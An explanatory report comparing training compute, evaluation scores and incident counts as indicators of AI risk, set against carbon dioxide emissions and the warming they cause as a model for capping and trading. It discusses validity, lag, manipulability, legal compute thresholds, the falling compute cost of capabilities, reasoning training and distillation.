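# Cause-side and outcome-side indicators of AI risk: compute, evaluation scores and incident counts

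## What is a risk indicator, and what makes one good?

A risk indicator is something countable that people track because they cannot observe the risk itself. In climate policy, for example, a regulator who wants to limit the damage from a power station can measure the carbon dioxide it emits and set a limit in tonnes. AI has no obvious equivalent. A regulator could measure the chips a company buys, the training it runs, its models' test results, its sales of access to them, and the harms it learns about, but it is unclear which of these measures, if any, could serve the same purpose.

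Some writers would measure compute, the arithmetic that goes into building a model. In the World Economic Forum article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable permits for compute, arguing that data centres already meter and bill for it. Christoph also concedes that "compute is not harm".

### Risk, and the path to harm

In safety engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) both use this definition. The paper points to industries that quantify risk. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

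The simplest way to combine the two parts is to multiply each possible harm by its probability and add up the results:

expected harm = Σ (probability of each outcome × its severity)

An activity that kills ten people every year has the same expected death toll as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing ten thousand. But someone counting deaths would record ten a year from the first and quite possibly none for several centuries from the second. Koessler and colleagues note that many regulators, for this reason, limit how often accidents of each size may happen rather than relying on a single average.

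Harm from AI comes at the end of a chain of events. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the chain into development of a capability, its diffusion to users, its use, an initial harm and the wider impact. In the paper's example, a cybercriminal uses a general-purpose model to automate spear phishing (sending deceptive messages tailored to particular people). The initial harm occurs if a message works and the criminal gets into a company's systems. If the company makes weapons and the criminal sells its secrets to a foreign state, people may eventually die. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that there are several equally valid ways to divide the chain. For measurement, it helps to start a step earlier, with what goes into the model, and to treat safeguards and deployment together.

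| Step | In the phishing case | What one can count there |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A developer spends chips, data and electricity on training a model | Training compute, in FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic) |
| Capabilities | The model can write a convincing message to a named employee | Scores on capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do |
| Safeguards and deployment | The developer releases the model behind filters, and the criminal looks for a way round them | How often the safeguards hold; how many people use the model |
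| Incidents | The criminal gets into the company's systems | Recorded incidents |
| Total harm | The stolen secrets cost money, security or lives | Partial estimates only |

Training compute, evaluation scores and incident counts are the main candidates for an indicator of AI risk, but they leave two rows of the table uncovered. One is the middle row, which matters because the same evaluation score can go with very different risks. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, address this by pairing key risk indicators with key control indicators. Once a model crosses the threshold on a risk indicator, such as its performance on certain tasks, a control indicator, such as the success rate of the safeguards, has to reach its own threshold. A risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how the hazard leads to harm, connects the pair to the level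 of risk that society will accept. The pair still leaves out much that lies outside the company, and Koessler and colleagues mention the number of malicious people with access to a model, their skill and willingness, and how well society has prepared.

The other uncovered row is total harm. Incident databases give only a lower bound for it, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), and a full account would also subtract whatever harm AI prevents by displacing other causes. Some harm may never show up as a countable incident, because it may not happen on any particular day. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) gives the example of AI-generated misinformation that wears down public trust. The paper traces the chains that lead to such harm forwards from a capability or backwards from a damaged institution.

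### Cause-side and outcome-side, leading and lagging

Cause-side indicators, such as emissions, training compute and evaluation scores, measure something that comes before harm and helps to produce it. Outcome-side indicators, such as incident counts, measure harm, or events close to harm, after they have happened.

Industrial safety has an older pair of terms, leading and lagging indicators. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines them in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants and other sites where a major accident is possible. A leading indicator comes from routine checks that people are carrying out key safety activities as intended, while a lagging indicator shows that a desired safety outcome was not achieved. HSE recommends using one of each for every important control, which it calls dual assurance. A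 firm that looks only at failures learns of a weakness after something has gone wrong, and chance often decides whether a failure ends in a small mishap or a catastrophe.

In practice the line between leading and lagging indicators is blurry. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, considers an alarm that fails during a scheduled test. The failure is a leading indicator by the guide's formal definition, because a routine check found it, but a lagging one by the guide's distinction between inputs and outcomes, because a barrier has failed. The four tiers of indicator used by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, are also hard to divide. They run from the most serious releases of hazardous material down to everyday management discipline. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018) classes a smaller release as a lagging indicator that also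 works as a leading one for a possible larger release, and near misses can fall under either heading. Hopkins concluded that the labels matter little so long as a measure shows how well the controls are working.

The match with cause-side and outcome-side indicators is also loose because HSE's leading indicators concern the barriers around a hazard, while training compute concerns the hazard itself. A leading indicator might record whether somebody tested an alarm on time. Training compute is more like the quantity of fuel in a tank, and a very large tank can be very safe. Of the AI measures in the table, only the success rate of safeguards is close to what HSE means by a leading indicator.

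### Validity, lag and manipulability

CCPS asks that an indicator be reliable, repeatable, consistent and comparable, which essentially means that different people counting the same thing should get the same number. The indicator should also be relevant and independent of pressure to reach a particular result. The list leaves out timing because the tiers already account for it.

Validity is how closely changes in an indicator follow changes in the risk it is meant to represent. Airlines record the injuries that keep their staff off work, but Hopkins points out that nobody in the industry would use this figure to measure flight safety. Oil companies have been less careful to separate the two kinds of risk. Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, the site's rate of recordable injuries was a third of the industry average, and BP had paid the whole workforce a bonus for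 improving it. Between 2002 and 2004, the yearly number of spills and other releases of material rose from 399 to 607. The injury rate mostly reflected accidents such as slips and falls, which have little to do with the risk of an explosion.

Lag is the delay between a change in risk and its appearance in an indicator. Its opposite is lead time, which is how far ahead of harm an indicator changes. For example, a factory may go many years between fatal accidents. If its managers stop maintaining the machine guards, the danger rises at once, but the death count may stay at zero for years. Hopkins adds that even then, a single death is not enough to show that safety has got worse. Rare events therefore lengthen the lag, even if every accident is recorded the same day.

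Manipulability is how far the people being measured can move an indicator without a matching change in risk. Suppose a firm judges its managers by the number of staff they have trained. They can raise the number by shortening the course. Hopkins, whose example this is, stresses that nobody has to lie: a manager can shorten a course in good conscience, whereas to understate a rate of equipment failure takes some dishonesty. That makes failures the safer thing to reward, although counts of activity are usually easier to produce. (The general tendency of a measure to go bad once it becomes a target is known as Goodhart's law.)

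### Early or close to harm

These qualities trade off against each other. Indicators close to the cause are available early and easy to count, but many steps separate them from harm. Indicators close to the harm are clearly relevant, but they come late and often provide too little data.

Training compute is the clearest case of an early measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using it in regulation, partly because developers can calculate it before training starts and outsiders can verify it. The paper also describes compute's correlation with risk as the measure's most important feature and perhaps its most controversial. Koessler and colleagues call compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and consider capabilities a better one, since the danger stems from what a model can do. They think direct estimates of the likelihood and severity of harm would be better still in theory,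 but are too unreliable to base decisions on alone.

Incidents have the opposite problem because they come late, and the law can delay them further. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) examines SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, under which the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may well notice the theft but never see the harm, because it happens on somebody else's systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma", because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed.

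Hopkins's rule for choosing a point on the chain is to measure the harm itself when it is frequent. By his figures, well over 10,000 miners a year were dying in Chinese coal mines. If the industry had doubled its safety audits and the death rate had not changed, nobody should have believed that the mines were safer. When harm is too rare to give a rate, his rule is to measure the nearest upstream events that are frequent enough to give one. A single refinery may go decades without a catastrophe but have hundreds of leaks a year, so the leaks can be measured instead.

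Applied to AI, the rule would have a regulator count cases of AI-assisted fraud directly and use evaluations or compute for catastrophes that have never happened. This seems right, but it works only if the event being counted is part of the same causal sequence as the feared one. A leak and an explosion both begin with something escaping from a pipe, whereas a fall from a ladder has no such connection to an explosion. Hopkins cites the complaint that many commentators have wrongly taken minor accidents for precursors of major ones. Similarly, a rise in deepfake incidents may have no bearing on the chance that a model helps somebody build a biological weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of how to identify risks without historical precedent when the recorded cases are unrepresentative.

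### What the indicator is for

How good an indicator has to be depends on its use. The least demanding use is to trigger closer scrutiny. A false alarm then leads only to an unnecessary inspection, so the measure can be crude as long as it is available early, is inexpensive and seldom misses a dangerous case. The EU's AI Act uses compute this way. It classes general-purpose models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and their providers must then evaluate them and report serious incidents. Koessler and colleagues support using compute as an initial filter, but not to decide whether a company may go ahead with a risky training run or release. For that decision, they want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds.

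Tracking a trend is harder, because the number has to mean the same thing this year as last, and it usually needs a denominator. CCPS has a settled one for chemical plants:

event rate = (number of events ÷ total hours worked) × 200,000

AI has no such settled denominator. In a case study of conversational AI and self-harm, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that incidents rose between two periods but use rose much faster, so total harm went up while harm per use went down. Which trend is relevant depends on the question. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that without such context, people are likely to conclude from incident reports that AI is becoming more hazardous when it is becoming more common. The incident count itself can also mislead. CCPS observes that when a company starts collecting near-miss reports, their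 number tends to climb at first, which is a good sign because staff have begun to notice near misses.

An indicator has to meet the strictest requirements when it is used to cap or price an activity. A cap applies to a total, so the units must add up. Trading lets one company's unit replace another's, so a unit must carry roughly the same harm whoever produces it. Companies also gain or lose money on every unit, which gives them a lasting incentive to look for ways to change the count. Whether a unit is suitable also depends on which harm the cap is meant to limit. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes an annual limit on the FLOP that companies use to run models for consumers, in order to save energy and cut emissions. FLOP are a fairly natural unit for that purpose, since arithmetic takes electricity. A cap meant to limit misuse would have to treat a FLOP used for forecasting the weather as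 equal to one used for a model that can break into a power grid. Carbon dioxide does not have this problem, because a tonne of it warms the planet by about the same amount whatever its source. Climate scientists express this regularity as the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE).

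## Why can emissions stand in for climate harm?

Emissions lead to climate damage in four steps. Burning coal, oil or gas releases carbon dioxide (CO2), which raises its concentration in the air. The extra CO2 traps heat, and scientists express the strength of this effect as radiative forcing, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The trapped heat raises the temperature, and higher temperatures harm people through heatwaves, floods, failed crops and rising seas. Scientists can estimate the first three steps fairly well. The fourth step, from temperature to harm, is much less certain, yet governments still cap and price emissions.

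### From emissions to temperature

An international team of researchers publishes accounts of the world's CO2 emissions every year. The latest edition projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, or Gt) for 2026, according to the Global Carbon Project's summary, *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Fossil fuels and cement make up 38.2 Gt of that total, and changes in land use, such as deforestation, contribute the rest.

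Land and oceans absorbed 49% of CO2 emissions over the past decade, and the rest stayed in the air, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The concentration in the air should reach 427.7 parts per million (ppm) in 2026, a rise of 2.2 ppm. Since 1 ppm amounts to about 7.8 Gt of CO2, the air is gaining roughly 17 Gt in a year when people emit 43.3 Gt. Because the air gains less than people emit, nature must be absorbing more CO2 than it releases, so it cannot be the source of the rise.

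Physicists can calculate forcing from concentration. They know from laboratory measurements which wavelengths of infrared radiation CO2 absorbs, and so how much less heat escapes to space when there is more of it. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put the forcing from CO2 since 1750 at 2.37 watts per square metre and the forcing from all human influences at 3.10. Other greenhouse gases add to the total, while aerosols (fine particles, many of them from burning fuel) lower it by 0.96 by reflecting sunlight.

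Temperature also changes for natural reasons, so researchers have to separate the human part. One way is to run climate models with every known influence, then with only the sun and volcanoes. *Climate Change 2021* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021), an assessment for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), shows that only the runs with human influence reproduce the observed warming. Forster and colleagues combine three attribution methods and estimate that people caused 1.24°C (likely range 1.0 to 1.5°C) of the 1.26°C of warming observed between the late nineteenth century and 2016–2025.

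### The warming per tonne

A regulator does not have to repeat these calculations for every power station, because the warming that CO2 causes is close to proportional to the total amount that people have ever emitted:

CO2-induced warming ≈ TCRE × cumulative CO2 emissions

Allan and colleagues give a best estimate for TCRE of 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt. They consider it likely, meaning a probability of at least 66%, that the true value is between 0.27 and 0.63°C. When or where people emit the CO2 makes almost no difference. For the emissions of 2026, the formula gives

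0.45°C × 43.3 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.02°C

or about a fiftieth of a degree from one year. At the two ends of the likely range the answer is 0.012°C or 0.027°C, which differ by a factor of about 2.3.

The proportionality between emissions and warming is partly a coincidence. As CO2 builds up, each further tonne traps slightly less heat, because the gas already in the air absorbs much of the radiation at the relevant wavelengths. But the oceans take up a smaller share of each further tonne, so more of it stays in the air, and the two effects roughly cancel. Allan and colleagues are confident that the relationship holds for the emissions they project up to 2050. They have little evidence that it would also hold if people removed more CO2 than they emitted.

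The 2.3-fold uncertainty in TCRE is a less serious flaw in a unit of account than it may seem, because the error is the same for every tonne. If the true TCRE is at the top of the range, a tonne from a Polish power station and a tonne from an Indonesian forest fire both cause more warming than expected, by the same proportion. A country that halves its emissions therefore halves its contribution to warming, whatever the true value is.

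The uncertainty does affect how strict a cap should be. Allan and colleagues estimated that emitting another 900 Gt of CO2 from the start of 2020 would leave a 17% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, while emitting 300 Gt would leave an 83% chance.

Forster and colleagues have since updated this remaining carbon budget, using TCRE to convert a temperature limit into tonnes. They start with 1.5°C and subtract the 1.24°C people have already caused and another 0.10°C expected from other gases and aerosols. This leaves 0.16°C, which at 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt allows about 360 Gt from the middle of 2016–2025. People had emitted 213 Gt of that by the end of 2025, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost use up another 7 Gt. The published result, for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C, is 130 Gt, or a little over three years of emissions.

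The equivalent budget at the start of 2020 was 500 Gt. Emissions since then account for about 250 Gt of the fall. Most of the rest comes from a new estimate of how much warming will appear as aerosol pollution declines. So a cap in tonnes may need revising when the science changes.

### Adding, exchanging and checking tonnes

Because warming depends on total CO2 emissions, a government can set a national limit in tonnes and divide it among companies. Companies can then trade their shares of that limit, because a tonne of CO2 has the same effect wherever it is emitted. The gas stays in the air long enough to spread around the globe.

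Other pollutants lack this property. Aerosols fall out of the air within days or weeks, so their effect depends on where people emit them. Forster and colleagues do not report a global average concentration for these short-lived pollutants, because levels vary too much from place to place and monitoring networks are too sparse. Estimates of soot emissions could also be wrong by a factor of two. A global market in soot permits would therefore make little sense, even though soot affects the climate too.

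Atmospheric measurements also provide an independent check on reported emissions. Most emissions figures start from records of activity, such as how much coal a country burned, which officials multiply by the typical emissions per tonne of coal. Companies and governments sometimes manipulate these accounts, but the gas ends up in the air whatever they report. Researchers can measure its concentration at many places and use the movement of the air to work out where it came from, a method called atmospheric inversion. Forster and colleagues cite several studies that compared such estimates with national inventories and found that the inventories understate emissions on average, especially for methane.

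This check can find large or persistent errors but is poor at finding small ones. According to CSIRO, the pandemic cut global fossil CO2 emissions by 5.7% in 2020. Allan and colleagues found no detectable drop in the rate at which CO2 was building up in the atmosphere, because the amount that land and oceans absorb varies from year to year. If a global fall of that size can go undetected, one country's false report easily could too.

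### The lag between emission and warming

Katharine Ricke and Ken Caldeira estimated in 2014 that the warming from a single release of CO2 peaks about ten years later. Kirsten Zickfeld and Tyler Herrington replied in 2015 that the delay grows with the size of the release and can reach several decades or centuries, though they agreed that most of the warming comes early.

A policy's effect takes longer to show up in the temperature record. Allan and colleagues expect temperature trends to take around 20 years to diverge by more than natural variability, even between a low-emissions future and a high-emissions one.

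The average global temperature fell from 1.51°C above the late nineteenth-century level in 2024 to 1.39°C in 2025, although people went on emitting more than 40 Gt of CO2 a year. Natural variability had made 2024 unusually warm. The drop of 0.12°C was about six times the warming that one year's emissions cause, so a government that judged its climate policy by annual temperature would have mistaken the drop for progress. Emissions figures are available within months.

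### Errors in the count

Forster and colleagues estimate the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 at 56.8 ± 5.5 Gt of CO2 equivalent, a unit that converts other gases to CO2 at a conventional rate. The 90% confidence interval is about ±10% for the total, compared with ±8% for CO2 from fossil fuels and industry, ±30% for methane, ±60% for nitrous oxide and ±70% for CO2 from land use.

Land use is the least certain part of total CO2 emissions, but it can determine whether the total rises or falls. Total emissions are on course for a record in 2026, but Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes the whole increase to land use. If land-use emissions had stayed at their 2025 level, the total would have fallen slightly. Researchers also revise past years with each new edition. In the latest one, they raised their estimates of historical fossil emissions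 by about 0.3 Gt a year, roughly twice the fall they project for 2026.

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Countries' own inventories for 2023 add up to 10.6 Gt less than the total Forster and colleagues calculate, mainly because the two treat forests differently. Trees grow faster when there is more CO2 in the air, and governments subtract this extra growth from their emissions if it happens on land they manage. Forster and colleagues treat it as a natural process and leave it out. The gap comes from the accounting rules, so better instruments would not close it.

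### From temperature to damage

TCRE does not measure how much harm a given amount of warming does. That harm depends on how many people live in places that flood or overheat, how well they have prepared, and how one values what they lose. A heatwave that kills thousands in one city may kill far fewer in another where most homes have air conditioning.

Economists try to put all this into one figure, the social cost of carbon, which is the money value of all the future damage from one more tonne of CO2. They have to estimate how losses grow with temperature, decide how to compare a loss in a poor country with one in a rich country, and choose a discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. The choice of discount rate alone can change the figure severalfold. If a tonne emitted today causes $1,000 of damage in a hundred years, that damage is worth $52 today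 at a discount rate of 3% a year and $226 at 1.5%. Climate measurements cannot settle which rate is right, because the choice depends partly on what people now owe to people who are not yet born.

Official US estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide vary widely. The first Trump administration used values of about $1 to $7, counting only damage within the United States. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency published values of $120 to $340, depending on the discount rate, and counted damage worldwide. This spread is much wider than the factor of 2.3 in TCRE.

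Damage may also grow faster than temperature. Allan and colleagues cannot rule out abrupt changes, such as much faster melting of the Antarctic ice sheet, and they expect such changes to become more likely with further warming. A tonne emitted in 2050 might therefore do more damage than one emitted now.

Every tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in a given year does the same damage, however large that damage is, because it all enters the same atmosphere. A cap-and-trade scheme relies on this equality and can work without an agreed social cost of carbon. A government that wants to set a carbon tax equal to the damage needs that figure and has to choose it from a very wide range of estimates.

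### What other climate indicators add

Climate scientists rely on other indicators as well as emissions. Forster and colleagues track twelve sets of indicators, drawn from more than 40 datasets and arranged from cause to effect. Greenhouse gas emissions come first, and the table groups the other eleven.

| Indicators | Recent value | What they add to emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas concentrations | CO2 at 425.6 ppm in 2025 | A check on reported emissions and on how much land and oceans absorb |
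| Short-lived pollutants; radiative forcing | Total human forcing of 3.10 watts per square metre in 2025 | The effect of aerosols, which a count of greenhouse gases leaves out |
| Energy imbalance | 1.12 watts per square metre over 2013–2025 | The rate at which the planet is gaining heat, most of which goes into the oceans |
| Observed warming; human-induced warming | 1.39°C and 1.37°C in 2025 | The result so far, with natural variability separated out |
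| Remaining carbon budget | 130 Gt from the start of 2026 | How many more tonnes fit within a temperature limit |
| Hottest days on land; marine heatwaves; rainfall; sea level | 58 days of marine heatwave a year over 2016–2025 | Conditions closer to the harm itself |

The energy imbalance is the best example of something emissions figures would miss. It is the difference between the energy the Earth receives from the sun and the energy it sends back to space. In theory, it should have grown by less than the forcing in recent years, because a warmer planet also radiates more heat. The best estimates fit this, with the imbalance up by 0.33 watts per square metre since the IPCC's 2021 assessment and the forcing up by 0.38. Even so, the imbalance has risen by about 40%, a trend Forster and colleagues describe as higher than expected. Their possible explanations include errors in the observations,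 changes in clouds and a climate that is more sensitive than scientists thought. If the climate is more sensitive, each tonne does more harm than the current TCRE implies, which emissions figures alone could not show.

All twelve sets are physical measurements or calculations based on them, and none counts deaths or lost income. They are expensive to maintain, and this independent check on emissions exists because governments have paid for it for decades. Forster and colleagues warn that funding decisions threaten several American satellite missions and that many countries have cut back on weather balloons.

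### Conditions for an AI measure

An AI measure would have to meet six conditions to support a cap or a market as emissions do. People would not have to agree on the money value of the harm, since carbon markets work without such agreement.

1. The units add up. Total risk has to depend on the sum of the units, as warming depends on cumulative emissions. If the unit were training compute, two models trained on 10^25 FLOP each would have to be about as dangerous together as one model trained on twice that amount.
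2. One unit can replace another, because each carries about the same risk. If the estimate of that risk is wrong, it has to be wrong by the same proportion for every unit.
3. There is a known conversion from units to harm, or to something close to harm, as temperature is for the climate. It can be imprecise, provided that researchers can say by how much. For AI, this conversion would have to come from risk models.
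4. The conversion is stable. TCRE should stay nearly constant for decades, so a tonne means the same thing in this year's accounts as in next year's. An AI unit would have to keep its meaning from one generation of models to the next.
5. People can count the units before the harm happens, under an agreed rule about what to include.
6. Outsiders can check the count without relying on the companies' reports. Training or running a model would have to leave some trace that others can measure, as burning coal leaves CO2 in the air.

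## How well does training compute track AI risk?

Training compute comes closest to meeting the last two of these conditions. Developers can count it before a model does any harm, and outsiders have some ways of checking the count. The other four conditions are harder to meet because they concern how much danger each FLOP adds.

### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts as it works through text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, and then works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. This gives the standard approximation:

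training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A more detailed calculation in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. For models that use only part of the network for each token, only the active parameters are counted.

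The other method uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At a peak of 300 trillion operations a second per chip and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, even when some inputs are guesses. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, would need about a thousand years at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP.

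Deciding which compute to count is harder than calculating the total. The European Commission wants developers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. That includes pre-training (the long first stage, when a language model learns to predict text), later fine-tuning, and generating any private synthetic data (training material written by another model). If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the compute used to train any larger model that this one learned from or reward models, which score a model's answers while it learns. Their estimate has to be accurate to within 30%.

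### The legal thresholds

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents | Since January 2026 |
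| SB 53, large developers | 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in annual revenue | Also publish and follow a safety framework | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same compute and revenue thresholds | Similar to SB 53 | From January 2027 |

Exceeding the EU threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, a status that brings lighter duties on documentation and copyright.

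Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU amended the Act in July and postponed many rules on high-risk systems, but according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, the duties for the largest general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

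### The case for compute

Compute became a legal measure mainly because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Researchers have found scaling laws, which describe how a model's error in predicting text (its loss) falls smoothly as developers increase compute, with data and parameters in proportion. Models that predict text better generally also perform better on practical tasks.

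Meta's Llama 3 models allow a nearly controlled comparison. Meta released eight text-only versions, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months in 2024, so its methods had little time to improve. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, uses these models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI pre-trained with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, performed at least as well as predicted from this estimate.

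Compute is also an early indicator. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know that a model will pass a threshold one to three weeks before the main training run, because a run of that size needs a budget and reserved chips. The run usually takes two to six months, so a regulator could hear about a model months before anyone can use it.

The cost of training keeps small organisations below regulatory compute thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the price of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million and of 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) makes the same point and adds that a threshold lets regulators leave universities and individual researchers alone.

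Outsiders can partly check the compute count, though not as independently as they can measure carbon dioxide in the air, which doesn't depend on anyone's reports. A regulator can ask for both kinds of estimate and compare them with each other or with the data centre's electricity use. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between two estimates as evidence of misreporting. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and can report this without seeing the model. But a developer who falsified all the figures consistently would pass. Checking is also limited because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider.

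### From operations to danger

Heim and Koessler divide the path from compute to risk into three links: compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. Scaling laws describe the first link, and the other two are much looser.

Loss can fall smoothly while a particular ability appears suddenly. Pistillo and colleagues report that early versions of GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply, and that performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Erben and colleagues find that compute helps predict average performance over many tasks but is unreliable for any single task. This is a serious weakness in a risk indicator, because a regulator worried about biological weapons needs to know about a few specific abilities, and a model's average over mathematics, law and translation is a poor guide to them.

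More capability does not always mean more risk. People rely on a better model for more important work, so its failures do more damage, but it also fails less often. Heim and Koessler say there is not enough evidence to tell which effect is larger. The link between capability and risk is clearer for misuse, because a more capable model can help with more dangerous tasks, but the danger also depends on who has access and how well society can defend itself.

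Compute also fails the first condition, that the units add up. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that 10^27 FLOP would be enough to repeat the training of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, a million times. A million models like GPT-2 would be nowhere near as dangerous as one modern model trained with the same total compute. A cap on the industry's total training compute would therefore put no particular limit on what the most capable model could do.

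The same amount of compute can also mean different levels of risk in different kinds of model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models and a thousandth of that, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. There was some reason for the lower threshold, because specialised biological tools need roughly a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models. But data quality matters more for these tools, and Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for them at all.

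### The falling cost of a capability

The same capability takes less compute every year, because researchers find better training methods, better data and more efficient designs. If the compute it needs falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

years = log 10 ÷ log r

Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability requires 10^26 FLOP today. The table shows how soon a developer could train one with less than the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

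| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until the capability costs less than 10^25 FLOP | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 16 times | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP |

In 2024, Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI examined 231 language models and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls almost threefold a year. Epoch has since estimated that it falls about sixfold a year, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, have estimated about 16-fold.

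Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ho and colleagues looked at how well models predict text, while the higher estimates rely on benchmark scores, which also reflect improvements in the later stages of training. Settling the question would require experiments that compare old and new methods at the largest scale, which Erben and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive.

This uncertainty is worse than that in TCRE, because the compute needed for a capability changes every year and errors in the rate compound. Over two years, the compute needed falls ninefold by the lowest estimate and 256-fold by the highest. Companies also keep some of their methods secret, so the same amount of compute may produce a more capable model at one company than at another. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller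 model from Anthropic.

Chips are getting cheaper too. Heim and Koessler cite figures showing that the number of operations a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a capability that costs $70 million to train today would cost about $3.5 million in 2.1 years, which many more organisations could afford. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* suggests that the best models' capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

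Training compute counts include little of the research behind this decline. Media reports indicate that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 compute on experiments rather than on final training runs or serving users. The EU lets developers leave exploratory research out of the count, even if it leads to a more efficient training method.

### What a single total leaves out

Even if all developers trained their models at the same time and had access to the same algorithms, total training compute would not show important differences in how each developer used it. In 2025, Epoch AI and contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter described three problems. Some kinds of training compute raise capability much more than others, the total leaves out some training compute, and capability also depends on what happens after training.

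In reasoning training, a model learns to solve problems by working through them at length, often by trial and error. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of very hard science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch thinks the same amount of additional pre-training would have made almost no difference. If so, a FLOP of reasoning training improved the model far more than a FLOP of pre-training, although total training compute counts them equally. Part of o1's gain also came from letting it think for longer when answering, which doesn't count as training compute.

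In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning then usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, so leaving it out made little difference. By the time Epoch wrote its critique, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and Epoch expected that it could soon make up most of the total. The European Commission's definition covers more than pre-training, so this shift affects it less.

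Distillation is harder to account for. A small "student" model is trained to imitate a large "teacher", and it gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. If the same result held for a teacher trained on 10^26 FLOP, the student would need only 3 × 10^24, well under the EU threshold. The ratio may not hold for today's much larger models. But the Commission leaves the teacher's training out of the student's total, and distilled models are increasingly common among the leading companies.

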